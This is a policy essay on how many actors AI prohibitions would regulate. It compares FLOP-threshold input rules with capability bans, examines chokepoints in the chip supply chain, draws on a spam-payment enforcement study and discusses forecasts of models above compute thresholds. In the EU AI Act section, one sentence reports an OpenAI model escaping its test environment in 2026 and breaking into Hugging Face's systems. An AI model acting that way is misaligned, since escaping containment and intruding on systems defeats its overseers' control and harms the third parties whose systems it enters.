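# Chokepoints and Universal Bans: How Many Actors an AI Prohibition Has to Regulate

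## Input rules, capability bans and three ways to count whom they regulate

An AI prohibition is a law or treaty that forbids people to build or run certain AI systems because of the damage those systems might do. Proposals take two main forms. An *input rule* limits what goes into an AI system, such as chips, data-centre capacity or the amount of calculation used in training. A *capability ban* limits what the system can do, whatever its makers used to build it. The people a prohibition "regulates" may be those it legally binds, those who could break it, or those whom officials monitor, and these groups can differ in size by a factor of millions. The common shorthand that input rules regulate a few companies while capability bans regulate everyone doesn't specify which group it means.

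### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Making one takes a large stock of AI chips, which are data-centre processors for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100. A developer owns the chips or rents them from a cloud provider. It gathers and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other data, then begins pre-training. The model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Software repeatedly feeds it data, measures the error in its output and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the scientific evidence for policymakers, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

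Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They then connect the model to filters, tools and an interface, and deploy it to the public or only inside the company. Some developers publish the model's weights, making them *open weights* that anyone can download, run and modify.

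A *training run* is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model, so a large round of post-training counts as one. Including post-training matters more than it used to because, since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, and less from making models bigger, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

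### What FLOP measures

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s (often written FLOPS) is the number of these steps per second and measures hardware speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore occupy some 44,000 of these chips for twelve weeks at full rated speed. In practice it would take more chips or more time, because real runs reach only part of that speed.

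A developer can work out the total before the run begins. For a standard language model a good approximation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The formula does not specify which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That view was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that developers get more of their gains from post-training.

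### Two one-line rules

A simple input rule might ban any training run above 10^26 FLOP. FLOP thresholds already appear in legislation, mostly as triggers for reporting and testing duties. A simple capability ban might prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, defines superintelligence roughly as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

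Under the FLOP rule, a prosecutor has to prove how many FLOP the developer used to train the model. The developer knows this at least approximately, but outsiders often have to estimate it because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their training FLOP. Proof therefore depends on access to records, though not necessarily the developer's. Heim and Koessler argue that cloud providers can verify how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or its training data.

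The rule's main weakness is that the prosecutor does not have to prove danger. Training compute correlates with loss (a measure of the model's prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect. So the rule can forbid a very large run that produces a harmless model and allow a small run that produces a dangerous one. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only as a first filter for further scrutiny, and basing high-stakes decisions on measures of capability and risk. Heim and Koessler agree, and add that criminal law should not depend on a FLOP count at all. A flat prohibition at 10^26 FLOP is thus cruder than many supporters of compute thresholds want. Its defence has to be that having a clear line that applies early justifies forbidding some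 harmless runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues along these lines, conceding that compute is an indirect proxy for risk but favouring it because it is objective.

The capability ban targets the actual danger, unlike the FLOP rule, but it leads to disputes over evidence. The prosecutor has to prove what a system can do by testing it, and the results depend on how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out. Sanders and Casar extend their definition to systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so a court would also have to judge models that do not yet exist.

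Input rules and capability bans also differ in when a breach comes to light. A developer knows from its own plans, before a training run starts, that the run will exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the run crosses that threshold at a definite moment. Such a run is also hard to hide. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. There is no comparable moment for a forbidden capability, which may be present for weeks before anyone tests for it and may surprise even the developer. It may also emerge later, during post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would.

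This affects who has to comply. The FLOP rule applies to whoever carries out the training run, and lawmakers can extend it to the firms that supply or rent out the chips. The capability ban applies to anyone whose work gives a system a banned capability, which could include a small team that modifies an open-weights model and has never carried out a large training run. A ban can also reach beyond developers. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the Sanders–Casar bill also covers people who possess or fund a forbidden system.

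Some proposals fall between input rules and capability bans. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit is closer to a capability ban because loss is a property of the model rather than an input, but a developer can still read it off as a number. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and describes its advantages and drawbacks. Pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still use reinforcement learning to make the finished model much more capable.

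### Bound, able to violate, supervised

*Persons bound* are everyone to whom the prohibition legally applies. The text of the law determines who they are, and technical progress does not change who is included.

*Persons able to violate* are those who, at a given time, have the money, hardware and skill to do what is prohibited. They include people abroad whom the law does not bind. Their number can change from year to year, and it can jump after a first breach because of distillation, a cheap technique for training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires the stronger model to exist already, so it helps later violators much more than the first.

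*Persons supervised* are those the rule requires to report, hold a licence or admit inspectors. Lawmakers decide who they are, and may well include firms that would never break the prohibition themselves, such as a cloud provider that only rents out chips.

| Rule | Persons bound | Persons able to violate | Persons supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide law | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Almost every adult | Almost no one |
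| Licensing of plutonium and enriched uranium | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Very few, mainly those who already hold the material | Licence holders |
| Speed limit | Every driver | Almost every driver | Drivers who pass a patrol or camera |
| No training run above 10^26 FLOP | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Organisations with enough chips, money and skill | Whomever the law names |
| No person may develop superintelligence | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Unknown | Whomever the law names |

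Homicide law works tolerably well even though almost all adults are unsupervised and able to break it. Most people do not want to kill, deaths usually come to light, and the police can trace the killer from the victim. Terrible as a murder is, the state survives it and can punish the killer afterwards.

Plutonium is different because even one bomb is unacceptable, so states control the material before any crime occurs. The ban on unlicensed possession applies to a baker as much as to a reactor operator, but inspectors don't visit the baker, because a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, specialised facilities. Close supervision of the few who hold the material also keeps the number of people able to violate the ban low. Heim and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. They think penalties after the fact suit many of its harms, and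 reserve controls in advance for harms too large for anyone to compensate for.

A measurable threshold does not guarantee a small regulated population, as speed limits show. Like the FLOP rule, a speed limit uses a measurable number as a proxy for danger, and a driver who exceeds it breaks the law whether or not anyone was at risk. But nearly every driver can exceed a speed limit, and the police check only a sample. Far fewer actors can cross the FLOP threshold because doing so is expensive. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, using what they called a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices. If that cost fell to the price of a car, the FLOP rule would have the same enforcement problem as a speed limit.

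### Where the shorthand fails

If we count the people a rule legally binds, an input rule regulates few actors only when it places duties on particular kinds of firm. For example, a law might require chip makers to record their customers, or cloud providers to report very large jobs, and place no duties on anyone else. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that thresholds often determine which organisations a policy covers. But the rule "no training run above 10^26 FLOP" isn't limited to particular kinds of firm. It binds everyone, from a schoolteacher to OpenAI, so by this count it regulates as many actors as the ban on superintelligence.

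Whether the capability ban or the FLOP rule has more potential violators depends on how much training compute a superintelligent system would need, which nobody knows. If it would need 10^28 FLOP, everyone able to break the ban could also break the FLOP rule, but not everyone able to break the rule could break the ban, so the supposedly universal prohibition would have fewer potential violators. If it would need only 10^24 FLOP, the ban would have more.

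The available evidence does not settle the figure, but it does show that a model can be highly capable without one of the largest training runs. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's digest of the *International AI Safety Report*. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported, and the company says these include models that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would therefore not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's lower compute use bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

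The organisations able to exceed the threshold also include some outside the famous laboratories. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. This estimate measures capacity, not how many other owners have enough of it in one place for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

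Lawmakers can make the number of persons supervised small or large under either kind of rule. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence for every person and entity, but the agency they propose would monitor frontier AI systems, which few organisations make. An input rule that required cloud providers to check every customer's identity would bring an enormous number of ordinary businesses under supervision for the sake of a handful of large training runs. Heim and colleagues would limit such checks to direct purchasers of large amounts of AI computing.

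### Cost, visibility and durability

The cost of a prohibition comes from supervising people and investigating suspected breaches. The number of people bound is a poor guide to that cost, since forbidding millions of people to do something they cannot do costs almost nothing. Comparing the two kinds of rule therefore requires working out how many people the state must watch under each, and how closely.

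What inspectors can observe also matters. Chips and electricity use leave physical traces, but a capability shows only when someone tests for it, and an inspector has to know that a system exists before testing it.

An arrangement can also weaken over time. Training gets cheaper as methods improve and hardware spreads, so the group able to violate the law can outgrow the group under supervision even if the law stays the same. Heim and colleagues think the effect depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. If the danger comes from the most capable models of the day, it may stay limited to a few very large spenders for as long as bigger training runs keep producing better models. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, each gain in efficiency puts that level within reach of more people. A ban on systems that match human performance sets its threshold at a fixed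 level.

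## What makes a company or facility a chokepoint

An input rule can leave most people unsupervised only if anyone who wants to break it needs something from a small group that officials can supervise. A *chokepoint* is a stage of production where that is true. Four conditions have to hold there at once:

- Few companies or sites supply the stage, so officials can keep track of all of them.
- Nobody can carry out the prohibited activity without what they supply.
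- A customer they turn away cannot quickly or cheaply find another source.
- The suppliers can recognise the prohibited use and refuse to serve it.

Many businesses meet most of these conditions but fail one. A data centre usually depends on a single local grid company that it could not easily replace, but the grid company sees only a large electrical load and cannot tell a forbidden training run from video streaming. The publisher of a programming library that every AI developer uses would not be a chokepoint even if it were the only such publisher in the world, because the developers already have copies.

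Whether a stage is necessary depends on the prohibition. Breaking a ban on training runs of 10^26 FLOP requires AI chips almost by definition, because nobody can carry out such a run without many of them. Chips are a chokepoint for superintelligence only if superintelligence needs a lot of compute.

### The case for compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that compute meets these conditions because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a highly concentrated supply chain. They rate data, algorithms and skilled people lower than compute on every one of these properties. A finished model is also harder to control than the hardware that produced it, because people can copy it at almost no cost and run a single copy on perhaps a few dozen chips.

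The claim about detection holds up well for buildings. By 2024 a leading AI cluster contained tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts, and its data centre could cost billions of dollars and needed permits and a power allocation. Developers have since come to use much more power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. A more ordinary difficulty is that, when they wrote, most large data centres held general-purpose hardware, so inspectors can list buildings from satellite images without learning which ones train AI.

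Compute is excludable because whoever has the chips can disconnect a user, and because two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms are much harder to restrict. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But when a chip is sold, the power to exclude users passes to the buyer. Nvidia can decline to sell a chip, but it normally cannot switch the chip off after the sale.

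A chip owner that trains its own models has no outside customer to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI points out, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could cut them off. Google's and Meta's AI labs belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips. If one of those labs wanted to break the rule, the chokepoint holder and the violator would be the same company, and officials would have to supervise it directly or regulate a company one stage further up the supply chain.

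Inspectors with access to a building can easily count the chips and look up their specifications. Outsiders' estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That unit is rough, since it converts chips by their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, and real performance also depends on the workload. Counting the FLOP in a particular training run is a separate task, and Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that the methods for it were not fully standardised.

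The weakest part of the case for treating compute as a chokepoint is the claim that AI developers cannot do without it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, far faster than chips got cheaper, so developers evidently thought it worth paying for. That shows compute is very valuable, but not that it is indispensable. They also acknowledge, as a limit of their approach, that some specialised models need little compute and could still be dangerous, and they recommend against regulating small-scale computing.

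### Counting the suppliers

Advanced chips are made with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think manufacturers could produce high-end chips without them, but significantly less efficiently. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, a label for more advanced generations of manufacturing, and Samsung had the other 10%. These market shares, cited by Sastry and colleagues, are old and exclude companies that make chips only for themselves.

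AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists three makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, mostly because SK Hynix lost share. A buyer refused by one maker could therefore probably switch to another before long, so a control on this memory has to bind all three, which requires both South Korea and the United States to cooperate. No fourth maker appeared during that year, although the Chinese company CXMT, which is not on the high-bandwidth list, grew from 4% to 10% of the wider memory market.

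Nvidia dominates chip design but has serious competition. It shipped about 65.5% of the computing power that five major designers delivered in the last quarter of 2025, according to a graphic on the data site Voronoi, and Google shipped about 22%. Sastry and colleagues had put Nvidia's share above 90%, but they counted only data-centre GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes, and Google's AI chips are a different type. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, more than any other owner, and that about three quarters of Google's holding consists of its own chips. A rule requiring Nvidia to record its customers would therefore miss most of Google's compute.

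Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nobody has a complete list of the other owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* attributes a significant minority of the total to "other" customers, outside the largest cloud companies, the frontier developers and Chinese buyers.

The available market shares for cloud services cover business spending on all kinds of cloud infrastructure, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63%, up from 61% two years earlier. But newcomers can grow quickly. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI, grew from almost nothing into one of the ten largest providers within two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps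 Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reported that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten in the third quarter of 2026. A customer whom Amazon turns away might find a cloud company that did not exist a few years ago, provided that chip designers are willing to supply it.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share of world supply | Date | What they know about the final use |
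|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | All | 2024 | Which factory has the machine |
| Contract fabrication, 10 nm and below | TSMC, Samsung | About 90% and 10% | 2020 | The chip's design and who ordered it |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% (rounded) | Q2 2026 | Who bought the memory |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google | About 66% and 22% | Q4 2025 | The first buyer of the chip |
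| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% together | Q4 2025 | Their own work, and who rents from them |
| Cloud services of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 28%, 21% and 14% | Q4 2025 | The customer and the amount rented |
| Data centres above 100 megawatts | About 140 sites | No estimate | 2023 | The tenants and the power they draw |

Controlling most of a market may not stop a violator, who needs only enough of what is left over. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to a January 2026 news report, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even if the five biggest owners cooperated perfectly, the remaining 29% would come to more than 4 million, over ten times what OpenAI used at the end of 2024. Those chips have many owners in many countries, so nobody could easily gather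 them, but they would be enough for several very large training runs. At the lithography stage, nothing is left over because ASML has no competitor.

### Fewer actors upstream, and less knowledge

Officials can supervise fewer companies by regulating further up the supply chain, but those companies know less about how the chips are used. ASML sells machines to factories whose chips also go into phones and laptops, and it doesn't learn what anyone computes with them. TSMC sees the designs and can tell an AI chip from a phone chip. Nvidia knows its direct customers, and few of them are large. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Nvidia's own disclosures that four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. But most of these customers are cloud companies, which rent the chips to people Nvidia may never deal with. Only the cloud companies know who is doing the computing and roughly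 how much of it.

A refusal upstream also hurts a larger number of lawful users. The best-resourced frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and not all of that goes into building models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest for serving its products. If the others divided theirs the same way, less than a quarter of the world's AI compute went to research and training at these companies, and their largest training runs took only part of that. A cut in chip production meant to stop giant training runs would therefore mainly affect other uses of compute, including those of ordinary businesses that use AI.

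Some people would accept that drawback, and those who want all AI development to slow down wouldn't consider it one. But an upstream control has another weakness that matters to them too, because chips already delivered keep working. If ASML, TSMC and Nvidia had all closed on New Year's Day 2026, the 15 million H100-equivalents would still have been there. The stock would have stopped growing, though, and the five designers in Voronoi's count had shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

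### A moratorium on buildings

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would regulate the facility stage. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the US Senate in March 2026, before his superintelligence bill with Casar. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on a long list of matters, including federal review of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and limits on how data centres affect electricity bills and the environment.

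A site counts as an AI data centre under the bill if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts, based on its equipment alone, if it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling on the hardware itself.

Twenty megawatts is a low threshold by current standards. At OpenAI's ratio of computing to power at the end of 2025, 20 megawatts would support about 18,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 1% of what the company was using. About 140 data centres counted as large in 2023 under a 100-megawatt definition. The bill's threshold is a fifth of that, so it would probably cover many more sites. Some would have nothing to do with AI, such as a liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather, which would qualify under the equipment test if it drew enough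 power.

Violations of this prohibition would be about as easy to detect as violations of any prohibition can be, since a building site of that size is visible and needs a power connection. The Secretary of Energy could also issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, and would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its energy use and noise. But the moratorium applies to construction and leaves existing data centres free to operate, so a company that already had enough chips could begin a huge training run the day after the bill became law.

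A developer could also replace an American site with a foreign one. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Its definition of hardware covers semiconductors and every product that contains an integrated circuit, so whether an export is legal depends almost entirely on how the buyer intends to use it. The bill's regulation of facilities therefore relies on exporters further up the supply chain, who often don't know the final use.

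### When spam merchants lost their banks

During a campaign against online fraud, researchers watched individual merchants lose a supplier and look for a replacement. Around 2010, much junk email advertised drugs, replica watches and pirated software. In 2011 a team of computer scientists examined nearly a billion web addresses from such emails, traced the sites behind them to 45 sales programmes, and tried to buy from the major ones. Of 120 attempted purchases on prepaid Visa cards, 76 got as far as a bank's authorisation. Only 13 banks handled those 76, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam.

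Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian company having registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains. But merchants could buy a new domain for as little as a dollar and have it running in minutes, whereas opening a new bank account took days or weeks of checks. The researchers concluded that payment was the stage worth attacking, mainly because it was much harder to replace.

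Trademark owners and the card networks soon put the idea into practice. As Krebs on Security (2012) explained, Visa's and MasterCard's contracts with banks forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. When a card network receives a complaint, it warns the merchant's bank, which faces escalating fines if it neither contests the complaint nor acts to stop the sales. An investigator has to buy something from the merchant to find out which bank to complain about.

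McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, then measured the effect in *Priceless* (2012). They followed 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes for more than two years. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also had information on about 170 complaints, including when each was made. Whenever a merchant account showed no further activity, they recorded what happened to their next order from the same programme.

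| Next order after an account went silent | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove merchants away from their banks. Whether they drove merchants out of business is much less clear, since the share with no further successful order was almost the same with or without a complaint. The pattern differed by trade. For software, that share was 38% after a complaint and 18% otherwise, while for drugs it was 13% and 18%. These percentages are weak evidence by themselves, because they cover only 16 software accounts and 32 drug accounts with complaints, and the complaints were not assigned at random.

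What merchants told one another provides better evidence about the software trade. One programme announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for a new one. Soon afterwards, a forum member wrote that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a single software manufacturer, which complained about every programme and then targeted any new account a programme opened. Drug sellers faced a less thorough campaign and had more money to resist it. Even merchants who found another bank paid for the move. Banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a merchant who lost the account could lose that money too, in many cases more than $1 million.

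Merchants also learned to hide from the investigators. Some telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents, which sharply reduced sales. One advertiser said that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others disguised what they were selling by using false category codes. About 90% of drug transactions carried the correct code in 2010, but about 70% carried a false one by the last two months of the study. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the products of the only manufacturer that was complaining. A few years later, according to McCoy (2016), rogue payment companies were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

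The last available alternative to a supplier may be a poor replacement. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When a campaign by researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, which no company could stop it from using. Customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

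The upstream stages of the chip industry should be much harder to replace than a bank in Latvia or Azerbaijan. A merchant could find another bank in weeks, but nobody has built a second ASML. In other ways, a chip supplier has less power over a developer than the banks had over merchants. A merchant needed a bank for every sale, so losing the account stopped its income at once, but a developer that owns its chips can keep training on them after the supplier cuts it off. The merchants also had to win over thousands of ordinary shoppers, who gave up when paying became awkward. A developer needs only one willing seller, and may put up with a great deal of inconvenience to find one.

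The campaign could also succeed despite many failures, because the manufacturer only needed most sales of pirated software to stop, even if a few merchants found new banks. A prohibition on a system that could cause a catastrophe has to stop nearly everyone, and in this campaign 69% of the accounts that drew a complaint had a working replacement at another bank.

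## How many developers a training-compute threshold covers

A cloud company can turn away forbidden training runs only if lawmakers have defined them. Most proposals do this with a *training-compute threshold*, a number of FLOP above which a training run or model falls under the rule. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule aimed at them automatically exempts smaller developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that governments could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

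Belfield also expected the threshold to rise over time. If governments don't raise it, more developers cross it every year as training runs grow.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

| Law or bill | Threshold | Size test | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
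| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | Developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Large developers of frontier models | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| S. 2938 (US Senate) | 10^26 FLOP | None | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use | Introduced in September 2025 |

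The EU regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 51 of the EU's *AI Act*, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period.

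In August 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some 30 other providers. This is the closest thing to an official count, but the Commission did not publish the full list, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Some of the recipients may have no model above 10^25 FLOP. Other providers appear to ignore the Act. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that a search for the training-data summaries that every provider must publish found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax.

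The Act also exempts models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu argues that this leaves it unclear how the law applies to unreleased models, including the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A prohibition on training could not keep that exemption, because a developer could build the forbidden system and never release it.

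Three US states have enacted frontier safety laws, according to ARI's policy blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. California's SB 53 counts retraining towards its 10^26 FLOP threshold, so a developer cannot stay under it by moving work from pre-training to post-training. The law reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act now has the same revenue test, but the version that legislators first passed applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Unlike the revenue test, that spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that trains an enormous model before it has anything to sell.

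The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) comes closest of the four to a prohibition, though it leaves training itself legal. Developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, weights and training data on request. Nobody could deploy a system above the threshold without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

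### From total compute to a number of models

The number of models above a training-compute threshold depends on how much compute developers use in total and how they divide it among models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number for each year to 2028. The forecast starts from total compute worldwide and uses 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

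Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast total AI compute would grow. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year. A separate forecast, which combined growth in the number of chips, their efficiency and the share of them used for AI, gave 3.4-fold. They weighted the forecast three times as heavily as the database figure, for growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They call this weighting subjective. Equal weights would raise their central estimate of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 from 81 to 101.

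Next they estimated how much of this computing goes into training models that developers release. They assumed 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users. Other public estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's GATE model puts training's share at 90% in 2025 and 70% from 2026, perhaps because it counts experiments as training. Using those shares would raise the central estimate for 2028 to 105. However, the paper prints identical results for an unrelated test, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

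The third step divides training compute among models of different sizes. Let *m* be a model's training compute as a fraction of that year's largest run. In the historical data, the share of all training compute that went to models of size *m* or smaller was close to

A(m) = m^k,

with *k* between 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* is 1, models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute take 90% of the total. Models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size take 9%, and the next tenfold band takes 0.9%.

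To convert these fractions into FLOP, they needed the size of the largest run, which they expressed as its share *s* of the year's training compute. That share was 46% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022 and about 10% for the largest model of 2024. For the forecast, they varied *s* between 5% and 50% and favoured lower values because they expected more developers to compete at the frontier.

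A smaller *s* means more models. The top band has 90% of the compute to spend, and a typical model in it (the geometric mean of the band's limits) takes *s*/√10 of the total, so the band holds roughly

0.9 ÷ (s/√10) ≈ 2.8/s

models. That comes to 5 or 6 when *s* is 0.5 and about 56 when *s* is 0.05. No other input has so much influence on the result, and six or seven years of data are thin evidence for it.

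Finally, their program filled each band with models of random size until it had used up the band's compute, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
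|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first three rows are running totals, so a model stays in the count after its developer withdraws it. They also include models available only in China, and video generators that may not count as general-purpose under EU law. But the database leaves out obscure models, which lowers the counts, and it misses more of them at thresholds further below the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable.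 The forecast is therefore a poor guide to very low thresholds, such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Checking the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. This is weaker support than a test on other years would give, because they had taken the method's parameters largely from the same period.

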